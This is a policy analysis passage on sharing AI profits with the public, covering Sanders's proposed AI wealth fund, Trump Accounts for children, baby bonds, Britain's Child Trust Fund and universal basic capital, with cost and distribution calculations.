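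In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggests a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, financed by taxing relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. He also mentions individual capital accounts, but no public fund. Sanders's bill overstates Anthropic's position by listing it among the industry supporters of a fund. The Anthropic page cited in the bill's summary is a survey of policy ideas, and the company's framework names AI wealth funds only as a possibility for a future in which unemployment exceeds its historical peaks.

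Sanders's bill is the most specific proposal. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, large AI models or advanced robotics. A company with other lines of business would first have to separate them, so that the public's half stake covered only the AI business. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors. Their goals would include worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, even where these conflicted with the interests of other shareholders. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it.

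Companies would probably challenge the levy in court. The LPE Project defends it by citing a 1929 Supreme Court decision that allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, and argues that company shares can serve as payment just as well. Unlike oyster shells, however, shares can carry votes on a company's board, and the Congressional Research Service treats the bill's constitutionality as an open question.

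The bill also doesn't ensure that the fund would have enough cash for its payouts. A 5 percent payout on $7 trillion requires $350 billion a year, but under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares. If the money came from dividends, the companies would also have to pay $350 billion to their private owners, for a total of $700 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was only $16.8 billion, and AI companies need much of their money for compute. For years, the fund might have to pay much less, sell shares after all, or wait for the companies to become far more profitable.

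Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June and found that 69 percent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 64 percent among a randomly chosen part of the sample that saw Sanders's name in the question. It was highest, at 81 percent, among people aged 18 to 29. As Verasight describes it, the question did not mention that pension savers already own part of that stock. Mentioning this might have changed some older people's answers.

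### A regulator that owns what it regulates

A government that owns shares in AI companies makes money when they grow, so it could be reluctant to restrain them. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a $60 billion stake, 2 percent of a $3 trillion company. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that public ownership ties the public interest to corporate profit. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want the government as a shareholder partly for protection from regulation and competition.

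Governments already have a similar interest through taxes. The federal government takes 21 percent of corporate profits, and a claim to half of the rest would raise its share to about 60 percent. Payments to individuals would make the conflict more visible. Under the 5 percent rule, a safety law that cut AI companies' value by a tenth would reduce each American's payment by about $100 a year.

Sanders's bill would give the shares to a commission separate from the regulators, to reduce the conflict between regulating AI companies and owning part of them. Commissioners couldn't own AI shares, and the fund couldn't rescue a failing AI company. But the president would appoint the commissioners, and Congress would still control how the payouts were used. Nonvoting shares would keep the government from controlling the companies, but it would still have an incentive to protect their profits.

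Current US practice gives little reason for confidence that a public wealth fund would be well supervised. When Congress created a $700 billion rescue fund in the 2008 financial crisis, it also set up a special inspector general and an oversight panel. Fortune (2026) reports that the government's recent stakes in companies, worth about $27 billion, have no comparable supervision.

### If AI companies disappoint

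Norway's fund owns shares in thousands of companies around the world, but a fund that holds only AI companies could lose most of its value in a crash like those that followed earlier technology booms. Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the government, would bear such losses. The state would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the payments would still receive less.

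A public wealth fund that owned shares in AI companies would give a young worker the insurance against job loss that those shares offer, without the cost of buying them. The insurance fails when AI replaces workers but competition keeps AI companies' profits low, because the gains then go to customers and to the businesses that use AI. A fund that also owned shares in those businesses would cover more of this risk.

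### Would companies invest less?

An unexpected levy would not discourage investment if nobody expected it to be repeated, since it would fall on companies that already exist. Sanders's bill doesn't meet that condition, because it would apply to every new AI company that reached $200 million in yearly receipts and to every share an existing one issued later, including shares paid to staff.

Suppose the fund already owns half of a company worth $100 billion, which now wants to sell $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. The company must give the fund one free share for each share it sells. The fund therefore still owns half of the company after the sale, and the old and new private owners share the other half. The old private owners gain half of the value the data centre adds, but give up $10 billion of shares to the new investors. They lose money unless the data centre adds at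 least $20 billion, twice what it cost.

A company that pays for the data centre from profits or a loan avoids this penalty because it issues no shares. The rule would therefore be hardest on growing companies with little profit, including some that might compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* raises a related concern about competition, and opponents quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad.

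The bill has rules against moving abroad to escape the tax, but they can't stop a founder from starting the next company in another country. Exempting shares sold for cash would remove the penalty on new investment. The fund's stake would then shrink whenever companies raised money, but the fund would keep its share of the original windfall.

### Pension savers and people abroad

A levy on AI shares would also reduce pension savings. Sanders's estimate implies that the AI businesses are worth $14 trillion, about a fifth of the $67.8 trillion of shares that American households own. If these businesses also make up a fifth of an index fund, giving half of their shares to the state would cut the fund's value by a tenth.

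A 65-year-old with $400,000 in such a fund would lose $40,000, which would have earned $2,000 a year at 5 percent. The public fund would pay them about $620 a year under the cautious rule. A 25-year-old with $8,000 in a retirement account would lose $800 and recover it from payouts in less than a year and a half. At these rates, anyone with less than about $124,000 in shares would gain more income than they lost. That includes most people in every age group, among them the many pensioners who own few or no shares.

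The bill would halve the stakes of foreign investors, such as Singapore's state fund and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, but only people in America would receive payments. A worker in India who lost a job to an American AI system would get nothing from the fund.

Other governments can buy AI shares for their own citizens, but they have to pay the market price. Norway's fund bought shares around the world long before the AI boom, so Norwegians already have a small claim on AI profits. The United Kingdom launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in British AI companies, or about £7 per resident.

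## Investment accounts for children

A government can give each child shares in an investment account that grows until adulthood, rather than keeping the shares in a public wealth fund and paying people the income. The United States has done this since July 2026 through Trump Accounts, which start with $1,000 for children born from 2025 to 2028. These children own shares long before they earn a wage, so they would benefit from an AI boom. But $1,000 is a small stake, and only about a quarter of eligible children have received it.

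### Equal deposits, baby bonds and family top-ups

A universal deposit gives every child the same sum. A baby bond gives poorer children more and, despite its name, is usually invested in a mixed fund that includes shares. Other accounts let families add their own money. Trump Accounts combine an equal deposit with family contributions.

Suppose a government has $2,000 to spend on two newborns, one with poor parents and one with rich parents. If investments return 5 percent a year after inflation, the children have these amounts at 18:

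| Policy | Child of poor parents | Child of rich parents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 for each child | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| $2,000 baby bond for the poorer child | $4,800 | $0 | $2,400 |
| $1,000 for each child, and the rich parents add $5,000 a year | $2,400 | $143,100 | $72,700 |

Equal deposits bring both children slightly closer to their elders' wealth but don't change the dollar gap between the two children. The baby bond brings their cohort just as close on average, and it also offsets a little of the advantage the richer child will get from their family.

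Top-ups narrow the average gap between generations the most, because they move money from living parents to their children. But the money stays in families that already had it, so the gap between the two children grows to $140,700. If the rich parents would have saved the same $5,000 a year for their child anyway, the account changes only how much tax the family pays.

### Trump Accounts in December 2026

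Congress created the accounts in a 2025 tax and spending law. The $1,000 goes to US citizens born from 2025 through 2028. Older children can have an account but don't get the money. Families, friends and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year, of which up to $2,500 can come from an employer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Accounts* (2026). Gifts from charities and governments don't count towards the limit.

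Until the year a child turns 18, the money has to stay in index funds of American shares with fees of at most 0.1 percent a year. Single-industry funds don't qualify, so parents can't put everything into AI companies, although an S&P 500 fund owns many of them. From January of that year, the account works like an ordinary retirement account. The owner can take money out for any purpose, but pays income tax on everything except the family's contributions. Before age 59½, the owner also pays a 10 percent penalty on that taxable amount, except for college costs, the first $10,000 spent on a first home, and several other cases.

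Trump Accounts opened for contributions on 4 July 2026. The Treasury began creating them automatically on 1 October (CBS News, *Trump Accounts will automatically be created for up to 60 million kids*, 2026), and within a week about 70 million children had one (Cirrone, *President celebrates automatic enrollment of 70 million Trump Accounts for children*, 2026).

Even with automatic enrolment, a parent must still claim the account and request the $1,000 deposit. By early December about 1.7 million children had received it, roughly a quarter of those eligible, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation quoted in Political Wire's *Millions Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts* (2026).

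In *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly*, Primack (2026) attributes the slow uptake to low awareness of the programme, dislike of the president's name and a fiddly sign-up process. In a September survey, only 55 percent of eligible parents had heard of the accounts. Primack expects claims to rise in the coming tax season, when most tax-filing services will offer the option. Children born after 2028 will not receive the $1,000 deposit unless Congress renews it.

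EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that on 1 December the White House said more than 27 million accounts held over $9 billion, including more than $1 billion from family and friends. That is about $330 per account. Another $1.7 billion came from federal deposits. Most of the rest is probably from a $6.25 billion gift by the computer-maker Michael Dell and his wife Susan, which provides $250 each for 25 million children. Dell says more than 90 percent of the gift has yet to be claimed by parents. If the White House total includes the whole gift, over half of the $9 billion is in accounts that no parent has claimed.

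### Gifts of shares

Several of the donors have profited from AI. Dell's company sells AI servers, and Sanjay Mehrotra, who runs the memory-chip maker Micron, is giving $250 million, according to ABC News' *Trump Accounts launch July 4, giving newborns $1,000. Here's what to know* (2026). An Anthropic founder also plans a large gift, according to Reuters' *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026).

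SpaceX (2026), the rocket company that also rents compute to Anthropic, made the largest pledge. It promised one new share to every active account, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, will match each share from his own holdings. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, values the two shares at about $255 per child, or nearly $18 billion in total if all 70 million accounts qualify. SpaceX has not said whether unclaimed accounts count as active.

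SpaceX's half of the gift works like a very small version of the share levy in the previous section. Issuing 70 million shares for free shrinks every existing holder's stake by about 0.5 percent. Musk owns roughly 45 percent of the company, so he pays for nearly half of this too. The other shareholders pay the rest, and if they resemble shareholders in general, most of it comes from older people.

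A gift in one company's shares is riskier than the same sum in an index fund. Parents generally can't refuse donated shares (Almazora 2026, *Musk’s SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts’ stock rules to the test*), and the account must keep them for five years or until the year the child turns 18, whichever comes first. SpaceX's share price fell by about 13 percent between Musk's first promise in October and his larger one in late November (Berkowitz 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*).

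Donors also have little control over which children benefit. To stay outside the $5,000 limit, a gift must give the same amount to every account holder in the country, in a given area or born in given years. The Dells chose ZIP codes with median incomes below $150,000, which is well above the national median, so many children who aren't poor qualify.

### Which children gain most

*Trump Accounts Give the Next Generation a Jump Start on Saving* (2025), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that a child whose family pays in the maximum every year would have $303,800 at 18 if American shares earn their average past return. That figure ignores inflation, and at 2.5 percent inflation it would be worth about $195,000 in today's money. Washington Monthly (2025) assumes a lower return of 8 percent and gets about $191,000 before inflation.

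A child with only the $1,000 deposit would have much less. The economist Darrick Hamilton (2026), in *New School economist*, expects about $4,000, so family contributions matter far more than the government's deposit. McKinsey's *From access to assets* cites evidence from earlier programmes that taking part and continuing to contribute may matter as much as access to an account.

Hamilton's evidence on who would add money to children's accounts comes from 529 plans, tax-favoured accounts that American families use to save for education. Fewer than 1 percent of lower-income families with young children have one, compared with nearly 30 percent of the highest-income families. The wealthiest tenth own more than three quarters of the money in these plans. Hamilton is a leading advocate of baby bonds, but the figures come from 15 years of the Fed's wealth survey. Based on them, top-ups will probably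 widen the gap among children born in the same year.

Employer contributions could widen the gap further. The Congressional Research Service notes that 83 percent of the highest-paid tenth of workers have access to a retirement plan at work, compared with 36 percent of the lowest-paid tenth, and contributions to children's accounts may follow the same pattern. The tax break is also worth more to people who pay higher tax rates.

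Rich families have better places to save, though. According to the Cato Institute, existing accounts offer most families a bigger tax advantage. Withdrawals from a 529 plan, for instance, are tax-free when used for education. Much of what rich families give their children may therefore never enter a Trump Account, and some of what does will have come from another account. Datoc (2026) reports in *Trump Accounts draw $125 million in contributions in first five days* that 70 percent of personal contributions in that period were under $250.

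Savings can disqualify poor families from benefit programmes that have an asset limit. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Federal policymakers can ensure Trump accounts do not exacerbate inequality* warns that the law doesn't specify whether these accounts count towards such limits.

### Connecticut, Senator Booker and Britain

Other schemes give poorer children more. The table compares them with the Trump Account deposit, assuming about 3.6 million American births a year.

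| Scheme | Who qualifies | Public money per child | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump Accounts | US citizens born 2025–2028 | $1,000 | $3.6 billion a year if every family claims |
| Connecticut baby bonds | Babies whose birth Medicaid paid for, since July 2023 | $3,200 | $381 million for about 12 years of births |
| Booker's federal proposal | All American children | $1,000, plus up to $2,000 a year | About $60 billion a year |
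| UK Child Trust Fund | Births from September 2002 to 2 January 2011 | Usually £250, or £500 for poorer families; some children got a second payment at seven | About £2 billion in total |

Connecticut was the first American state to fund baby bonds. It identifies poor families through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and automatically enrols about 15,000 babies a year. Between the ages of 18 and 30, recipients can spend the money on education, a home or a business in the state, or retirement savings. The state expects each recipient to have $11,000 to $24,000, depending on when they claim it. The first recipients turn 18 in 2041, so there are no results for young adults yet.

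Senator Cory Booker's American Opportunity Accounts Act, first introduced in 2018, would be far larger. Booker estimated that a child from the poorest families would have about $46,000 at 18, and one from the richest about $1,700. He planned to pay for this with higher taxes on estates and capital gains, so much of the cost would fall on rich older people and their heirs. The plan would therefore narrow the wealth gaps between generations and among children. Hamilton cites a projection by Naomi Zewde that a well-funded programme could nearly eliminate the racial wealth gap in the cohorts it covers within about a generation and a half.

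Britain's scheme is the only one of the four whose children have reached adulthood in large numbers. Parents received a voucher to open an account, and if they didn't use it, the tax authority opened one for the child. It did this for more than a quarter of the roughly 6 million children. Nearly every child got money at the start, but many lost track of it. In 2024, about 670,000 people aged 18 to 22 had not claimed their accounts, which were worth roughly £2,200 on average and £1.5 billion altogether.

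To save money, the government stopped the payments before any of the children turned 18. The balances young people received don't measure how much wealthier the scheme made them, because there is no comparison group. A £250 deposit growing by 5 percent a year would reach about £600 after 18 years. Much of the average balance must therefore come from family savings and the larger or second payments that some children received.

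### What an experiment in Oklahoma found

In the SEED for Oklahoma Kids experiment, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis selected babies born in Oklahoma in 2007 from birth records and recruited 2,704 families. They randomly assigned 1,358 children to receive a 529 account containing $1,000. The other 1,346 formed the comparison group and received nothing, although their parents could open an account themselves. Poorer families in the first group could also get matching payments for several years if they saved in an account of their own.

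Almost every family offered the automatic account accepted it. But only about 17 percent of the mothers in this group also opened their own account, despite the incentives, compared with a few percent in the other group. Most families saved little or nothing extra for the child, so the gain in wealth came almost entirely from the deposit. This fits American and British experience, in which automatic enrolment reaches poor children whom sign-up forms often miss. Similarly, about 40 percent of families enrolled for Maine's college grants when they had to apply.

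The accounts also had small effects that did not depend on spending the money. When the children were about four, mothers in the first group reported fewer symptoms of depression, and their children had slightly better social and emotional development, especially in disadvantaged families. Mothers also kept higher hopes for their children's education. The children turned 18 only in 2025, so these findings do not cover their wealth as adults.

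### How far $1,000 goes

An account holding $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years at a return of 5 percent after inflation. It would grow to about $12,400 if AI raised the return to 15 percent for the whole period. The typical American family aged 65 to 74 has about $398,000 more than the typical family under 35. The account would cover 0.6 percent of that gap at the lower return and 3 percent at the higher one.

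Even 3 percent is an overestimate, because a 15 percent return would also enrich people who already own assets. If the older family earned the same return and spent none of it, the gap would grow as fast as the account, and the account would still cover only a quarter of 1 percent of the gap.

The date of the deposit matters as well. Suppose a share costs $100 and pays a $4 dividend, and its price doubles in 2027. A girl born in 2026 whose parents claimed her $1,000 straight away owns ten shares, now worth $2,000. Her brother, born in 2028, also gets $1,000, but it buys only five shares. If dividends also doubled, his shares pay $40 a year and hers pay $80. If dividends didn't change, his pay $20 and hers pay $40. He would need a $2,000 deposit to own as many shares as she does, but the law fixes the deposit at $1,000.

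Parents who delay claiming have the same problem, because their child gets half as many shares if prices double in the meantime. Hamilton worries that the programme could push up share prices, but $9 billion is about 0.01 percent of the value of the shares that American households own, too little to affect prices noticeably.

Who pays for the deposit also affects how much wealth it moves between generations. The Congressional Research Service notes that the deposit adds as much to the national debt as to the children's savings. At the real interest rate of 2.75 percent used earlier, $1,000 of debt grows to about $1,630 in 18 years. The child then owns $2,400 of shares, but taxpayers owe $1,630, and many of those taxpayers will be the same young people. A deposit funded by a tax on land or inheritances would cost young people much less.

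### People who are already adults

Americans aged 18 to 35 are too old for a Trump Account, and most have not yet saved or inherited much. They are also the most likely to be looking for a first job while AI takes over junior work. Many have newborns, but the money in a newborn's account belongs to the child. The main exceptions in this age group are abroad, such as Britons aged 18 to 24, most of whom have a Child Trust Fund or have already spent it.

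Universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in the economy's assets, would include these adults. Unlike a universal basic income, it would give people assets that produce an income, not just payments. It is the subject of a paper in the second volume of *The Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford essay collection.

Giving each of 340 million Americans $10,000 of shares would cost $3.4 trillion, or 5 percent of all the shares that American households own. If shareholders paid in proportion to their holdings, a 25-year-old with $8,000 of shares in a retirement account would give up $400 and receive $10,000. A 65-year-old with $400,000 of shares would give up $20,000 and also receive $10,000. Anyone with less than $200,000 of shares would gain. Unlike an account for newborns, this would move wealth to young adults immediately, and people alive now would pay for it.

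### If AI arrives before the money does

The oldest children with the $1,000 deposit can't withdraw anything until January 2043. If machines took over most work in 2035, the account of a child born in 2025 might be worth much more than expected, but the family couldn't use it to pay rent when the parents lost their jobs. If benefit offices counted the account as an asset, the family could also be denied help.

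If transformative AI arrives later, some account holders will already have sold their shares. Someone who empties the account at 18 would miss an AI-driven rise in share prices at 25. Morningstar assumes in its projections that people are more likely to cash out small balances than large ones, based on how workers treat their retirement accounts. If so, poorer children, who would tend to have smaller balances, would be the least likely to still hold their shares when a boom came.

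Baby bonds and similar accounts rely on people also having a wage. A few thousand dollars can pay for training or part of a deposit on a home, but training pays off only if there are jobs, and a bank gives a mortgage only to someone who can repay it. Brookings stresses that even baby bonds need a strong safety net. Without a wage, a person who spends $30,000 a year would use up $12,400 in five months. If they lost the money on a failed business, they could not earn it back.

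An account could replace a wage only if its owner could live on the returns. The table shows what it would take to provide $30,000 a year, in today's money and before tax, if the rate of return stayed the same throughout the owner's life.

| Yearly return after inflation | Needed at 18 | Deposit needed at birth | Cost for 3.6 million births a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $600,000 | $249,000 | about $900 billion |
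| 15% | $200,000 | $16,200 | about $58 billion |

A programme about as expensive as Booker's could give every newborn a permanent income at a 15 percent return, but the same income would cost 15 times as much at a 5 percent return. The lower cost is possible only if the government buys shares before investors have bid up their prices, or if returns stay high afterwards. The programme would also need to stop owners from selling the shares at 18, which would make each account work much like an individual stake in a public wealth fund.
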